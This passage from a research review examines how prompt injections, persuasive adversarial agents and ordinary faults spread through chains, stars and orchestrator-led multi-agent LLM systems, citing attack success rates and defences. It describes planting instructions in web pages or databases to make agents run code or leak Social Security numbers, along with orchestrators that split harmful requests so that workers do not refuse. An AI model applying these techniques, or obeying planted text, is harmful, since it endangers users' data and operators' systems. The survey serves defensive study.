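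The researchers also choose the path using a mathematical model that assumes almost the opposite of the pᵏ rule. Each agent has a contamination value between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated). At each step, the influence on an agent is the average contamination of the agents it reads, raised to a power greater than 1, such as 1.4. In a one-way chain, an agent reads only its predecessor, so a predecessor at 1 gives an influence of 1, and the contamination moves down the chain without weakening. An agent that reads one fully contaminated agent and three clean ones gets an influence of only 0.25 to the power of 1.4, or about 0.14, in the first step. The model therefore includes dilution by clean agents but no loss at the relays. It suits an attack disguised to survive every handoff, and would overestimate the reach of most others.

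### Nothing corrects what gets through

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests six existing systems with one faulty agent in each. The researchers either rewrote the agent's role description so that it made subtle errors or altered its messages. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, translating, and judging which of two texts was better. Performance fell by 23.72 points in the linear systems, 10.54 in the flat ones (where agents talk back and forth), and 5.51 in the hierarchical ones.

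In both linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code and a tester produced the final output. The error passed through only one hop, so there was little opportunity for the chain to weaken it. In the hierarchical systems, a judge or critic gave the final output, and Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer.

The three numbers probably make the gap between the shapes look cleaner than it is. Two systems with different roles represent each shape, and one of the flat systems has only two agents. One linear and one flat system ran only the coding task, which was the most sensitive to errors, while both hierarchical systems ran all four tasks. The paper's conclusion also puts the hierarchical systems' losses at 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, well above 5.51%.

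Repairing a chain gives better evidence that the lack of correction is to blame. One of the linear systems, Self-collaboration, solved 76.2% of coding problems when all its agents were healthy and 43.3% when the coder's role description made it faulty. Huang and colleagues then told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector that reviewed every message. The agents still worked in a line, but the score rose to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

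A check at the end of the chain may come too late, however. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied financial analysis pipelines in which each agent sees only its predecessor's text, never the source documents. Without any check, 60.7% of the false claims survived to the end. Checking the final text reduced this only to 58.4%, because earlier agents had turned specific, checkable figures into confident prose. This rewriting helped the false claims survive, although the same kind of rewriting can ruin an attacker's exact wording.

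Chataigner and colleagues suspect something similar in their ring of agents, where biased text that had passed through an intermediate agent sometimes seemed harder to resist than the same bias stated openly. Their ring differs from the chain they compared it with by adding a final step, in which A1 hears from A5 and decides again. This extra exchange reduced the effect of the bias. A1's final decision changed less than A5's did in the chain, wherever the researchers inserted the bias.

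Accidental faults can disrupt chains, as attacks do. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made messages between agents arrive late, incomplete, corrupted or not at all in more than 29,000 runs. Under these faults, sequential systems completed 3.3% of their tasks and hierarchical systems 3.2%, compared with 53.0% for flat systems.

The flat systems' advantage came almost entirely from the step in which an agent sends its evidence to a verifier or decision-maker. When that message was lost, flat systems succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the others, because the evidence could still arrive by another path. When the fault affected an earlier request or observation, the difference was below 0.7 points. More channels helped only when they gave the deciding agent a second source that the same fault had not reached.

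The poor result for hierarchies seems to contradict Huang and colleagues because the two teams use the word for different systems. Huang and colleagues' judge compares several answers to the same question, while the hierarchies in *When Messages Go Wrong* lacked evidence they needed when a handoff was missing. A relay that loses messages will stop some attacks, but it will also lose legitimate work. When only part of a message arrived, 76.2% of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

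### Whose output counts

Much of the disagreement about chains disappears once the attacker's position and the agent whose output counts are both known. Take the one-way chain of six agents again, with a transmission probability of 0.8 and A6 giving the final answer:

| Attacker's position | Other agents compromised, on average | Chance that A6 is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 54% | 33% |
| A2 | 47% | 41% |
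| A3 | 39% | 51% |
| A4 | 29% | 64% |
| A5 | 16% | 80% |

Moving the attacker from A1 to A5 cuts the average damage by more than two thirds and more than doubles the chance of a wrong final answer.

Huang and colleagues' linear systems resemble the last row, with the fault right next to the agent whose output counts. Yu and colleagues averaged over all the honest agents, apparently in a two-way chain with the attacker at one end. At the same transmission probability, an attacker at the end compromises 54% of the other agents on average, compared with 68% for an attacker at A3, so they seem to have placed theirs where it could do the least harm. The failed attacks in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* fit the first row. The browsing agent had taken in the malicious text, but the study counted only whether the system carried out the harmful action.

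Distance from the final agent doesn't reliably predict damage when the malicious content is the task itself. In MetaGPT, the other linear system, Huang and colleagues compared a faulty engineer with a faulty product manager, who works earlier in the chain. Based on the table above, the product manager should do less damage, but the system scored lower on coding problems with a faulty manager (22.0) than with a faulty engineer (26.8). The later agents had no reason to resist the manager's errors, because their job was to follow its instructions.

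## Attackers at the centre and at the edge of a star

Distance from the attacker protects agents at the far end of a chain, but no two agents in a star are more than two channels apart. The spread in a star therefore depends more on which agents hear from the attacker, and whether they hear from anyone else, than on distance. An attacker at the hub writes to every leaf, and the leaves hear from no one else. An attacker at a leaf writes only to the hub, which also hears from all the other leaves.

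Yu and colleagues found that moving their attacker off the hub made a difference of only about two points, but the leaves of their star also exchanged messages with each other. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, 2026) used a star without those extra channels and found a much larger difference. They also offer a mathematical explanation borrowed from research on how people influence each other.

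### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published their model of opinion change in 1990. In each round of discussion, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of what it thought before the discussion, what it thought in the previous round, and what its neighbours thought in the previous round:

bᵢ(t+1) = γ·sᵢ + (1 − γ)·α·bᵢ(t) + (1 − γ)·(1 − α)·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·bⱼ(t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
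|---|---|
| bᵢ(t) | Agent i's belief after round t, here the probability it gives to the attacker's answer |
| sᵢ | Agent i's belief before the discussion |
| γ | Stubbornness, the pull of the original belief |
| α | Self-weight, the part of the remaining weight that goes to the agent's own latest belief |
| wᵢⱼ | The share of agent i's attention that neighbour j gets; an agent's shares add up to 1 |

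Abedini and colleagues model the attacker as a committed agent, with γ = 1.

The beliefs soon settle at values that another round would not change, called the steady state. Setting bᵢ(t+1) equal to bᵢ(t) and solving gives

b = (1 − ψ)·s + ψ·n, where ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

Here n is the weighted average of the neighbours' beliefs, and ψ measures how far an agent follows its neighbours once beliefs have settled. Raising an agent's stubbornness or self-weight lowers ψ.

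### A worked example with six agents

This illustration assumes a stubbornness of 0.2, a self-weight of 0.3 and equal attention to every neighbour, values chosen for convenience rather than measured. In each round, an honest agent gives weight 0.2 to its original belief, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to its latest belief, and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to its neighbours, so ψ is 0.56 / 0.76, or about 0.737. The attacker's belief in its own answer is always 1 and the five honest agents start at 0, so each honest agent ends at 0.737 × n.

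When the attacker is at the hub, each leaf reads only the attacker, so n = 1 and every leaf ends at 0.737. The leaves approach this value quickly, reaching 0.56 after one round, 0.69 after two and 0.73 after three.

In a **fully connected** network, each honest agent reads the attacker and four honest agents, who all have the same belief b. This gives b = 0.737 × (1 + 4b) / 5, so b = 0.359.

When the attacker is a leaf, the hub reads the attacker and four honest leaves, and the honest leaves read only the hub. If the hub's belief is h, each honest leaf's belief is 0.737h, and h = 0.737 × (1 + 4 × 0.737h) / 5. The hub ends at 0.261 and the honest leaves at 0.192, an average of 0.206 across the five honest agents.

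The same calculation works for larger groups. The table gives the honest agents' average belief in the attacker's answer:

| Agents | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 21 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 101 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Adding agents doesn't dilute a hub attacker's influence, because each leaf still receives messages only from the hub. In the other two arrangements, each new honest agent takes some attention away from the attacker.

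That dilution depends on each agent dividing its attention equally among the others. If an attacker is persuasive enough to hold a fifth of everyone's attention whatever the size of the group, the average in a fully connected network stays at 0.36 even with 101 agents. Abedini and colleagues calculate how much attention an attacker needs before its view makes up more than half of the group's average belief, including the attacker's own belief. With the values used here and six agents, an attacker in a fully connected group needs 24% of each agent's attention, slightly more than the 20% it gets by default. A leaf attacker needs about 50% of the hub's attention. A hub attacker already has all of the leaves' attention, which is enough to pass the halfway mark.

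The model also helps to explain the small difference Yu and colleagues found. If the leaves form a ring, as in their study, a hub attacker brings the honest agents to 0.48 and an attacker on the ring brings them to 0.31. The gap between the two positions shrinks from 0.53 to 0.17 because the leaves now listen to agents besides the hub, and more agents read an attacker on the edge.

Abedini and colleagues show that if no honest agent is stubborn (γ = 0), a single committed attacker eventually converts everyone connected to it, directly or through others. The topology then affects only the speed. With a self-weight of 0.3 and six agents, the average belief after ten rounds would be almost 1 with a hub attacker, 0.78 in a fully connected group and 0.52 with a leaf attacker. In a study that stopped after ten rounds, a slow takeover could look like resistance.

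### The experiment

Abedini and colleagues then tested the ranking on real language models. Six agents answered multiple-choice questions alone, then discussed them for ten rounds. One hundred questions tested common sense, and another hundred required choosing the right software tool for a request. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own opinion and to rebut any agent that disagreed.

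The attack success rate in this study is the share of honest agents that gave the right answer before the discussion and a wrong one after round ten. It covers only questions that all the honest agents got right at the end of a run without an attacker, which removes most of the confusion the agents would have caused on their own.

The attack succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was at the hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% when the attacker was at a leaf. These rates are averages over models, datasets and four settings of the honest agents' personalities. The hub was the most dangerous position for every model family.

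These numbers are close to the 0.74, 0.36 and 0.21 of the worked example, but this is partly luck, because the example uses arbitrary parameters and gives an average strength of belief, while the experiment counts changed answers. The ranking is better evidence for the model than the closeness of the figures. Abedini and colleagues prove that, when honest agents share the same ψ and give an attacker the same attention in either arrangement, a hub attacker always does better than one in a fully connected group, which always does better than a leaf.

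The absolute rates depend heavily on how easily the defenders are swayed. In a separate comparison, the researchers paired a highly stubborn and persuasive attacker with defenders who were medium on both traits. Averaged over the three arrangements, the attack succeeded 49% of the time with Ministral-3-14B, 22% with Qwen3-235B, 19% with GPT-5 mini, 10% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 9% with GPT-OSS-120B. The mean of those five rates is 22%, while the three headline figures average about 41%. Even a 100% success rate against Gemini 3 Flash, which that comparison left out, would not close the gap. The other personality settings must therefore have produced defenders who were much easier to sway. In one prompt, the researchers told highly agreeable agents to treat almost any reasoning from a peer as a good enough reason to update.

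Making the honest agents more persuasive reduced the attacker's success more consistently than any other change to their personalities. In the model, this would correspond to honest agents winning attention that the attacker would otherwise get. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest language model, remained vulnerable in every setting, and the researchers suspect that it couldn't keep up the personality it was given.

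Going from four agents to eight lowered the attacker's success most in the fully connected and leaf cases and only slightly in the hub case. The model also predicts that group size matters less against a hub attacker, but it predicts no change among honest agents, the only ones the success rate counts. The slight drop must therefore come from something outside the model, or it may be noise. Abedini and colleagues count it as agreement with their theory because the attacker's share of the whole group's average belief falls slightly as the group grows, but that share includes the attacker's own belief.

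### How well the model fits

In each round the agents reported how likely they thought each answer was, and the researchers looked for the equation's parameters that best reproduced these reports. The agents did not use the equation themselves. It fit well, accounting for 85% to 98% of the variation (R² from 0.851 to 0.982). Gemini 3 Flash was the most predictable and Ministral-3-14B the least.

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit many curves, so the researchers also fitted theirs only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict rounds eight to ten, with R² between 0.766 and 0.968. This is a fair check but not a hard one. Abedini and colleagues note that discussions usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might also have done well. Updating the parameters after each new round improved the predictions, which suggests that the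 agents' stubbornness or trust drifts during a discussion, although the basic model keeps both fixed.

### Lowering trust in the attacker

The equation suggests three defences: making agents more stubborn, adding more agents, or reducing the attention that the attacker gets. Stubbornness makes it harder for the group to agree on anything, including a correct answer that only one agent has found. Extra agents cost money and help least against an attacker at the hub. Abedini and colleagues therefore focused on reducing attention to the attacker.

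Under their defence, the system's owner asks the agents some questions whose answers it knows and scores each agent's first attempt, before any discussion. The owner then attaches a trust weight to every message. The agents are told to rank their peers by trust and follow the most trusted ones instead of the majority. In the warm-up version, the owner sets the weights from ten questions at the start and never changes them. An agent that gets 80% right receives a weight of 0.8², or 0.64. In the spot-check version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the weights on a random fifth of the questions. A third version combines the two.

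The researchers also tested an attacker that knew which questions belonged to the warm-up and answered them correctly. The table gives attack success rates averaged over both datasets and all three arrangements:

| Model | No defence | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, attacker that first earns trust | Warm-up and spot checks, attacker that first earns trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
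| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The warm-up reduced an ordinary attacker's success with every model. Spot checks alone did so with four of the five, but with MiniMax-M2.5 they raised it from 0.10 to 0.16. Against an attacker that first earned trust, the warm-up did far more harm than good, because the honest agents now had instructions to believe the attacker. GPT-OSS-120B went from the most resistant model to the most easily misled. Adding spot checks undid much of this harm, but with three of the five models the attacker still did better than with no defence. The researchers describe this as trust dynamics holding up under adaptive attack, which overstates the result.

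The defence also needs someone who owns the whole system, sees every agent's first answer and has a supply of questions with known answers, and many networks have no such person. Abedini and colleagues set out to study open networks of self-interested agents without a central authority, and they acknowledge that the defence changes this assumption.

Lowering trust helped against a hub attacker. With GPT-5 mini, the success rate averaged over the three arrangements fell to 0.02, so the rate for the hub alone must have been below 0.08. Without the defence it was at least 0.19, because the hub attacker was the most successful of the three. In the model, lowering trust can't reduce a leaf's attention to the hub, because the hub is its only neighbour and its attention shares must add up to 1. A low trust label probably makes a leaf hold on to its own answer, which in the model is an increase in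 stubbornness.

### One reliable agent among unreliable ones

A hub can also spread good answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* by giving six of seven agents a weaker model. They were studying Byzantine fault tolerance, a system's ability to reach the right result when some members send wrong or contradictory messages. Classical methods work only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty.

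The "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and the honest one ran GPT-4o-mini. The weaker agents made mistakes without trying to mislead anyone, so the experiment tested error more than attack. With six weak agents in a seven-agent star, the honest agent can only be the hub, connected to six weak leaves, or a leaf connected to a weak hub.

| Task | Honest agent's position | Agents correct before discussion | Agents correct after discussion | Group answer correct |
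|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Hub | 64.29% | 87.14% | 9 of 10 |
| Maths | Leaf | 71.43% | 74.29% | 8 of 10 |
| Safety questions | Hub | 34.29% | 94.29% | 9 of 10 |
| Safety questions | Leaf | 22.86% | 34.29% | 1 of 10 |

Position made a modest difference on maths and a much larger one on the safety questions, which come from a set designed to reveal exaggerated caution in language models. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because the strong model tended to get them right and the weak one didn't, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the gap between one and nine correct group answers is hard to explain by chance.

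Zheng and colleagues then added a rule that an agent should adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. In the version where confidence is measured from the model's internal activations, only the honest agent of the seven was right at the start. Afterwards, all seven were right if the honest agent was the hub, and two were right if it was a leaf. In a chain, three were right. These figures match the number of agents directly connected to the honest agent, plus the honest agent itself. A hub can reach every other agent in one exchange, whether its answer is right or wrong.

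The researchers also placed weak agents at well-connected and poorly connected points of other networks, including the nodes with the most channels in a random graph. They conclude that the systems stayed reliable even when weak agents held critical positions, which is hard to reconcile with their results for the star.

### From a leaf through the hub

A leaf attacker is weaker than a hub attacker, but it can still spread malicious information through the hub. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compromised three agents at a time in chains, trees, stars and random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents, using planted instructions, poisoned memories and manipulated tools.

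Without a defence, the star had the highest attack success rate after three rounds in three of six test settings. In one of those, its lead over the chain was only 27.00% to 26.67%. The clearest result came from planted instructions on commonsense questions, where the success rate depended on how long the agents talked:

| Shape | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 31.0% | 39.7% | 42.3% |
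| Tree | 29.3% | 33.7% | 33.0% |
| Star | 33.3% | 45.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | 32.0% | 37.7% | 42.0% |

The attack success rates for the four shapes start within about four points of each other, and the star's then becomes the highest. This fits the researchers' explanation that a compromised leaf can push misleading content to the hub, which passes it on to everyone else. When the attack used manipulated tools, however, the star had the third-highest success rate, at 43.57% compared with 48.00% in the chain.

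The BlindGuard defence learns what normal conversations look like and, after each round, scores every agent on how far its message differs from the rest of the group's. It then cuts the outgoing channels of the three most suspicious agents. In the star, this lowered the attack success rate on the commonsense questions from 50.33% to 22.00%.

In one case that Miao and colleagues describe, the agents had to work out where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. A compromised leaf sent a wrong answer to the hub, and the detector then flagged the harmless hub. Cutting the hub's outgoing channels still stopped the spread, because the leaves had no other way to reach each other. In a random network, the wrong answer could have taken another path.

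This is a single case, and the defence worked by mistake. Silencing the hub also ends all useful communication in a star. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard hardly changed accuracy when there was no attack, but they measured this on commonsense questions that one agent can answer alone. Silencing the hub would probably reduce accuracy much more on a task in which each leaf holds part of the information.

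### Whether an attacker can find the hub

Abedini and colleagues chose where to place the attacker, but in their threat model the attacker knows nothing about the shape of the network. An attacker placed at random in a six-agent star would have a one in six chance of being at the hub. With their measured success rates of 65% at the hub and 24% at a leaf, it would succeed (0.65 + 5 × 0.24) / 6, or about 31% of the time, slightly less than the 33% they found in the fully connected group. The star is therefore more dangerous only if the attacker can target the hub, or if the hub is more exposed than the leaves.

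An attacker's position matters more as the network grows. In the worked example with 101 agents, an attacker at the hub brings the others to 0.74, while one at a leaf brings them to 0.01. An attacker placed at random in the star would bring them to about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.03 in a fully connected group.

Attackers can sometimes work out a network's topology, as they did from ordinary queries in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*. An attacker that controls one agent can also look at who sends it messages. In a star, a leaf receives messages only from the hub, while the hub receives them from every leaf, so an agent with many senders is probably the hub.

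A leaf attacker that has found the hub still has to compromise it or win enough of its attention for a takeover, which is about half in the worked example. Keeping the topology secret would make it harder to pick a target, but it wouldn't protect a hub that reads web pages, emails or other outside content, because an attacker can reach that hub without looking for it.

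## Orchestrators as filters and as relays

An orchestrator is a hub that splits the user's task, instructs the other agents (here called workers), decides who acts next and combines the results. The hubs in the agent discussions that Abedini and colleagues studied had no such authority, because they answered the same question as the leaves. An orchestrator can use its authority to reject a worker's bad answer, but it can also pass that answer on and tell other workers to act on it. When the user is the attacker, the orchestrator can break up a harmful request into steps so small that no worker recognises the harm.

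### Rejecting a worker's mistake

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the systems that a faulty agent harmed least had a judge or critic that saw several versions of the answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an orchestrator contains ordinary mistakes when there is no attacker. A 2026 revision extended the study to 260 combinations of model, task set and agent arrangement. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, crafting objects in Minecraft and fixing software, and the nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

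The study compared a single agent with four arrangements of three workers, and each setup had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget.

| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks solved | Task-level error factor | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Does everything itself | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Workers never talk; an aggregator joins their answers together without comparing them | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
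| Decentralised | Every worker reads every other over three rounds of debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator instructs the workers and checks their results over up to five rounds | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Centralised, plus some messages between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The task-level factor is a system's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent workers failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agent failed 53.4%, a factor of 1.18. Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, but only the independent arrangement falls in that range when the factor is calculated, as in the table, from their published average success rates. The other three arrangements did about as well as a single agent.

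The trace-level factor uses the tokens in each run's logs to estimate how much extra work the agents do because of coordination failures. An error can generate a lot of extra text without changing whether the task succeeds, so this factor can grow much larger than the task-level factor. The task-level factor can't exceed 100 / 53.4, or 1.87, which is the score of a system that fails every task. The 17.2 therefore can't mean that independent workers got 17 times as many tasks wrong.

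The trace-level numbers need some caution. The highest is for workers who never exchange messages, and the researchers recorded no coordination failures for that arrangement when they sorted errors by type. The factor also didn't predict success by itself once they controlled for other features of the systems, such as efficiency (p = 0.658).

The comparison by type of error is easier to interpret. Agents left out information they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in the independent arrangement and 8.3% in the centralised one, and contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Both arrangements are star graphs, with each worker connected only to a central point. But the aggregator in the independent arrangement passes on whatever it receives, while the orchestrator in the centralised one compares the answers and can send workers back to try again.

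The checking adds many turns. The centralised systems took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and on average solved no more tasks. The effect on success varied widely by task, though. It rose from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis, where workers could research separate aspects of a company at the same time, but fell from 56.8% to 28.2% in Minecraft crafting, where each step depends on the one before.

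An orchestrator can notice an odd answer only if it has something to compare it with. Suppose three workers each make mistakes independently 20% of the time, and the orchestrator makes none. If all three answer the same question and the orchestrator follows the majority, the result is wrong at most 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If each worker handles a different part of the task and the orchestrator needs all three parts, at least one part is wrong 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

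The gap widens if an attacker controls one worker. When three workers answer the same question, the attacker succeeds only if at least one honest worker makes a matching mistake, which happens at most 36% of the time. If each worker instead handles a different part of the task, the attacker always succeeds unless the orchestrator can check the compromised worker's part in some other way. Real workers are less independent than this calculation assumes, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and three workers that read the same poisoned web page may all return the same false claim.

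### Passing on what a worker read

An orchestrator depends on its workers' reports and changes its plan when a worker reports that it has finished, failed or needs help. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that outsiders can exploit this by planting a request in content that a worker reads. The request then reaches the orchestrator as part of a trusted worker's report. The paper compares the result to the "confused deputy" in computer security, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own permissions.

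The tests covered three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Averaged across models, a malicious web page led these systems to run the attacker's code 45% to 64% of the time. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran it every time. Older injection attacks almost never got the code to run, so resistance to them was weak evidence that the whole system was safe. In one Crew AI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running a file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely instead, but it ran the file a few steps later.

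Triedman and colleagues found every topology they tested vulnerable to hijacking, including an AutoGen set-up with no orchestrator, in which agents took turns in a fixed order. In every topology, agents could see some of the others' past actions, so planted content could spread with or without an orchestrator. The experiments date from March 2025, so the success rates may not hold for current models.

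Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, studied a case in which the orchestrator's position matters more. A company's staff ask an orchestrator questions about employees. One worker agent queries a database and another sends emails. The database agent can see the private part of the database, which contains Social Security numbers, only when the user asking has the right permissions. The attacker lacks them, so it plants text in the public part and waits for a privileged user's query to retrieve it. An attack counts as a success only if the correct private data arrives at the attacker's address.

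Four of the five models leaked data at least once. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once every 7 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56. These are averages over ten attack texts, so an attacker who knew which text worked best would need fewer queries. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked once in 500 runs on the smallest database, and only when the attacker knew its layout. Even that rate is not negligible because, as the researchers point out, a company of 100 people could reach 500 queries within five days.

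Naik and colleagues also tested the database worker alone and with an orchestrator between it and the user. Neither setup had an email worker, so the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public part of the database. The table shows the average number of queries per leak on the small, medium and large databases, for an attacker who didn't know the layout.

| Model | Database worker alone | With an orchestrator |
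|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 / 25 / 42 | 8 / 10 / 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167 / 250 / 167 | 42 / 46 / 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 / 30 / 39 | 24 / 41 / 62 |
| o4-mini | 250 / 250 / never | 225 / 500 / 450 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never / never / never | 78 / 450 / 500 |

The orchestrator made leaks roughly three to five times as frequent for GPT-4.1 and slightly less frequent for Gemini. It also made Claude Sonnet 4 leak for the first time. Values above 150 come from only a handful of leaks, so the differences for o4-mini mean little. An orchestrator may help the attack because it can send the worker back to follow the planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked in the email version, but its resistance looks less general here. The researchers suspect that its training taught it to distrust suspicious email addresses, which don't appear in this version.

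In these tests, a careful orchestrator did little to make up for careless workers. When Claude Sonnet 4 orchestrated GPT-4.1 mini workers, the system still leaked once every 6 to 16 queries, hardly better than when GPT-4.1 mini filled every role (once every 4 to 9). The weak worker had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator could filter only the paraphrase and never saw the original text, which it might have recognized as malicious. When GPT-4.1 mini orchestrated Claude Sonnet 4 workers, the system never leaked in four of the six conditions, and in the other two it leaked once in 84 and once in 250 queries.

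Kim and colleagues found something similar for ordinary mistakes. In web research, a weaker orchestrator with stronger workers did slightly better than the reverse for all three companies' models, by two to five tasks in a hundred. The difference is small enough to be only weak evidence, but it also suggests that an orchestrator can't easily repair bad input.

### Whom the orchestrator believes

An orchestrator that receives both good and bad answers may still choose a bad one. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator four workers, one with a risky goal and three that served the user. The orchestrator saw a label for each worker, such as its model, whether it was top-tier or cheaper, or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could change the label without changing the model behind it. They tested eight orchestrator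 models in three harnesses (the software that starts the agents and carries their messages), for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

Averaged over the 16 systems, orchestrators still acted on the risky worker's answer 72.0% of the time when another worker contradicted it. When they consulted all four workers, they had a safer answer available in 84.0% of tasks, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Swapping the labels for model family made the orchestrator obtain the risky answer nearly three times as often.

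The 72.0% covers only runs in which the orchestrator had received a contradiction. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the risky worker kept its authority after a contradiction. If those two figures refer to the same event, there were only about a thousand such runs, and some systems' rates must come from small samples. Acting on the risky answer didn't always end in damage. In one harness, Kimi K3 did so in 92.0% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.6%, yet Kimi K3 scored lower for harm in the final result (12.6 against 20.5). A language model assigned the scores, and it agreed reasonably well with experts on a sample of 96 runs (Cohen's κ of 0.72 for both measures).

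The paper's worked examples are weaker evidence about labels than the totals, because the models behind the labels also change in them. Still, hiding the labels was the defence that helped most consistently. Asking the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only when the harness returned enough of the workers' answers to check. Abedini and colleagues' defence, in which agents follow the peers with the highest trust scores, would have the same problem if an attacker could forge the scores.

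### Hiding the goal from the workers

The attacks described so far come from outside and target the user. In the tests by Hagag and colleagues, the user asks for something harmful, so the orchestrator has no bad worker to catch. They compared 13 arrangements, which varied in how the agents split the work, who talked to whom and what each could remember. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed alone and in three topologies with four specialist workers each. Their mesh is a fully connected network, in which any agent can hand work to any other.

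| Type of task | Harmful tasks tested | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 100 | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Code | 160 | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 44 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous topology for browser tasks and the least dangerous of the three for the other tasks. The desktop results deserve little weight because they rest on only two, four, seven and six completed tasks. The researchers also found errors in 7% of the automatic verdicts they spot-checked, which could change a ranking based on so few tasks. The reversal between browser and code tasks is much larger than that.

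Hagag and colleagues attribute the difference between the star and the mesh to which agents can see the full request. In their star, each specialist starts with an empty context and receives only the orchestrator's latest instruction. An agent working alone refused to send an email that impersonated a vendor to obtain project details. In the star, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, subject and text, and another to click "Send". In the mesh, every agent is responsible for the whole task and can see its goal, so any of them can recognise the harm.

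In the chain, each agent works from its predecessor's output. For code, the order is design, coding, review and testing, as in an ordinary software team. By the time the second agent starts, a request for malware has become a technical specification. In the browser chain, the agents click, fill in forms, scroll and navigate, which does not make a harmful request look legitimate in the same way.

The points at which the agents refused fit this account, at least in part:

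| Arrangement | Browser: refused while planning | Browser: refused later | Code: refused while planning | Code: refused later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.0% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 2.5% |
| Star | 45.0% | 2.0% | 25.6% | 31.9% |
| Chain | 53.0% | 6.0% | 8.1% | 26.2% |
| Mesh | 78.0% | 4.0% | 33.1% | 26.9% |

Browser specialists in the star almost never refused, while code specialists refused in about a third of tasks. This is probably because the star hides the goal much better in browser work. An instruction to click a button reveals nothing about its purpose, whereas an instruction to write a function has to describe what the function does.

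Visibility doesn't explain all the results. The orchestrator in the star sees the same full request as the single agent, yet it refused far fewer browser tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator divides up the work without assessing whether the task is safe. The result for the code mesh is also hard to explain, because its agents can see the goal but completed more than twice as many harmful tasks as a single agent.

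The researchers also gave all agents in the star a shared memory with everyone's actions and reasoning. Harmful completions rose slightly in browser tasks, from 31% to 33%, and from 17.5% to 23.8% in code. This suggests that hidden information was not the whole problem. A specialist told to fill in a form may not treat judging the project as part of its job, even if it can see what the project is.

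In the browser tests, adding an orchestrator did not by itself increase harm. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful tasks as a single agent, 5% when an orchestrator planned the work and handed it to one general worker, and 3% when the orchestrator approved one action at a time. With two specialists, the rate rose to 38%. In the coding tests, however, handing the work to even one general worker raised harmful completions from 9.4% to between 14.4% and 25.0%, depending on how closely the orchestrator directed the work.

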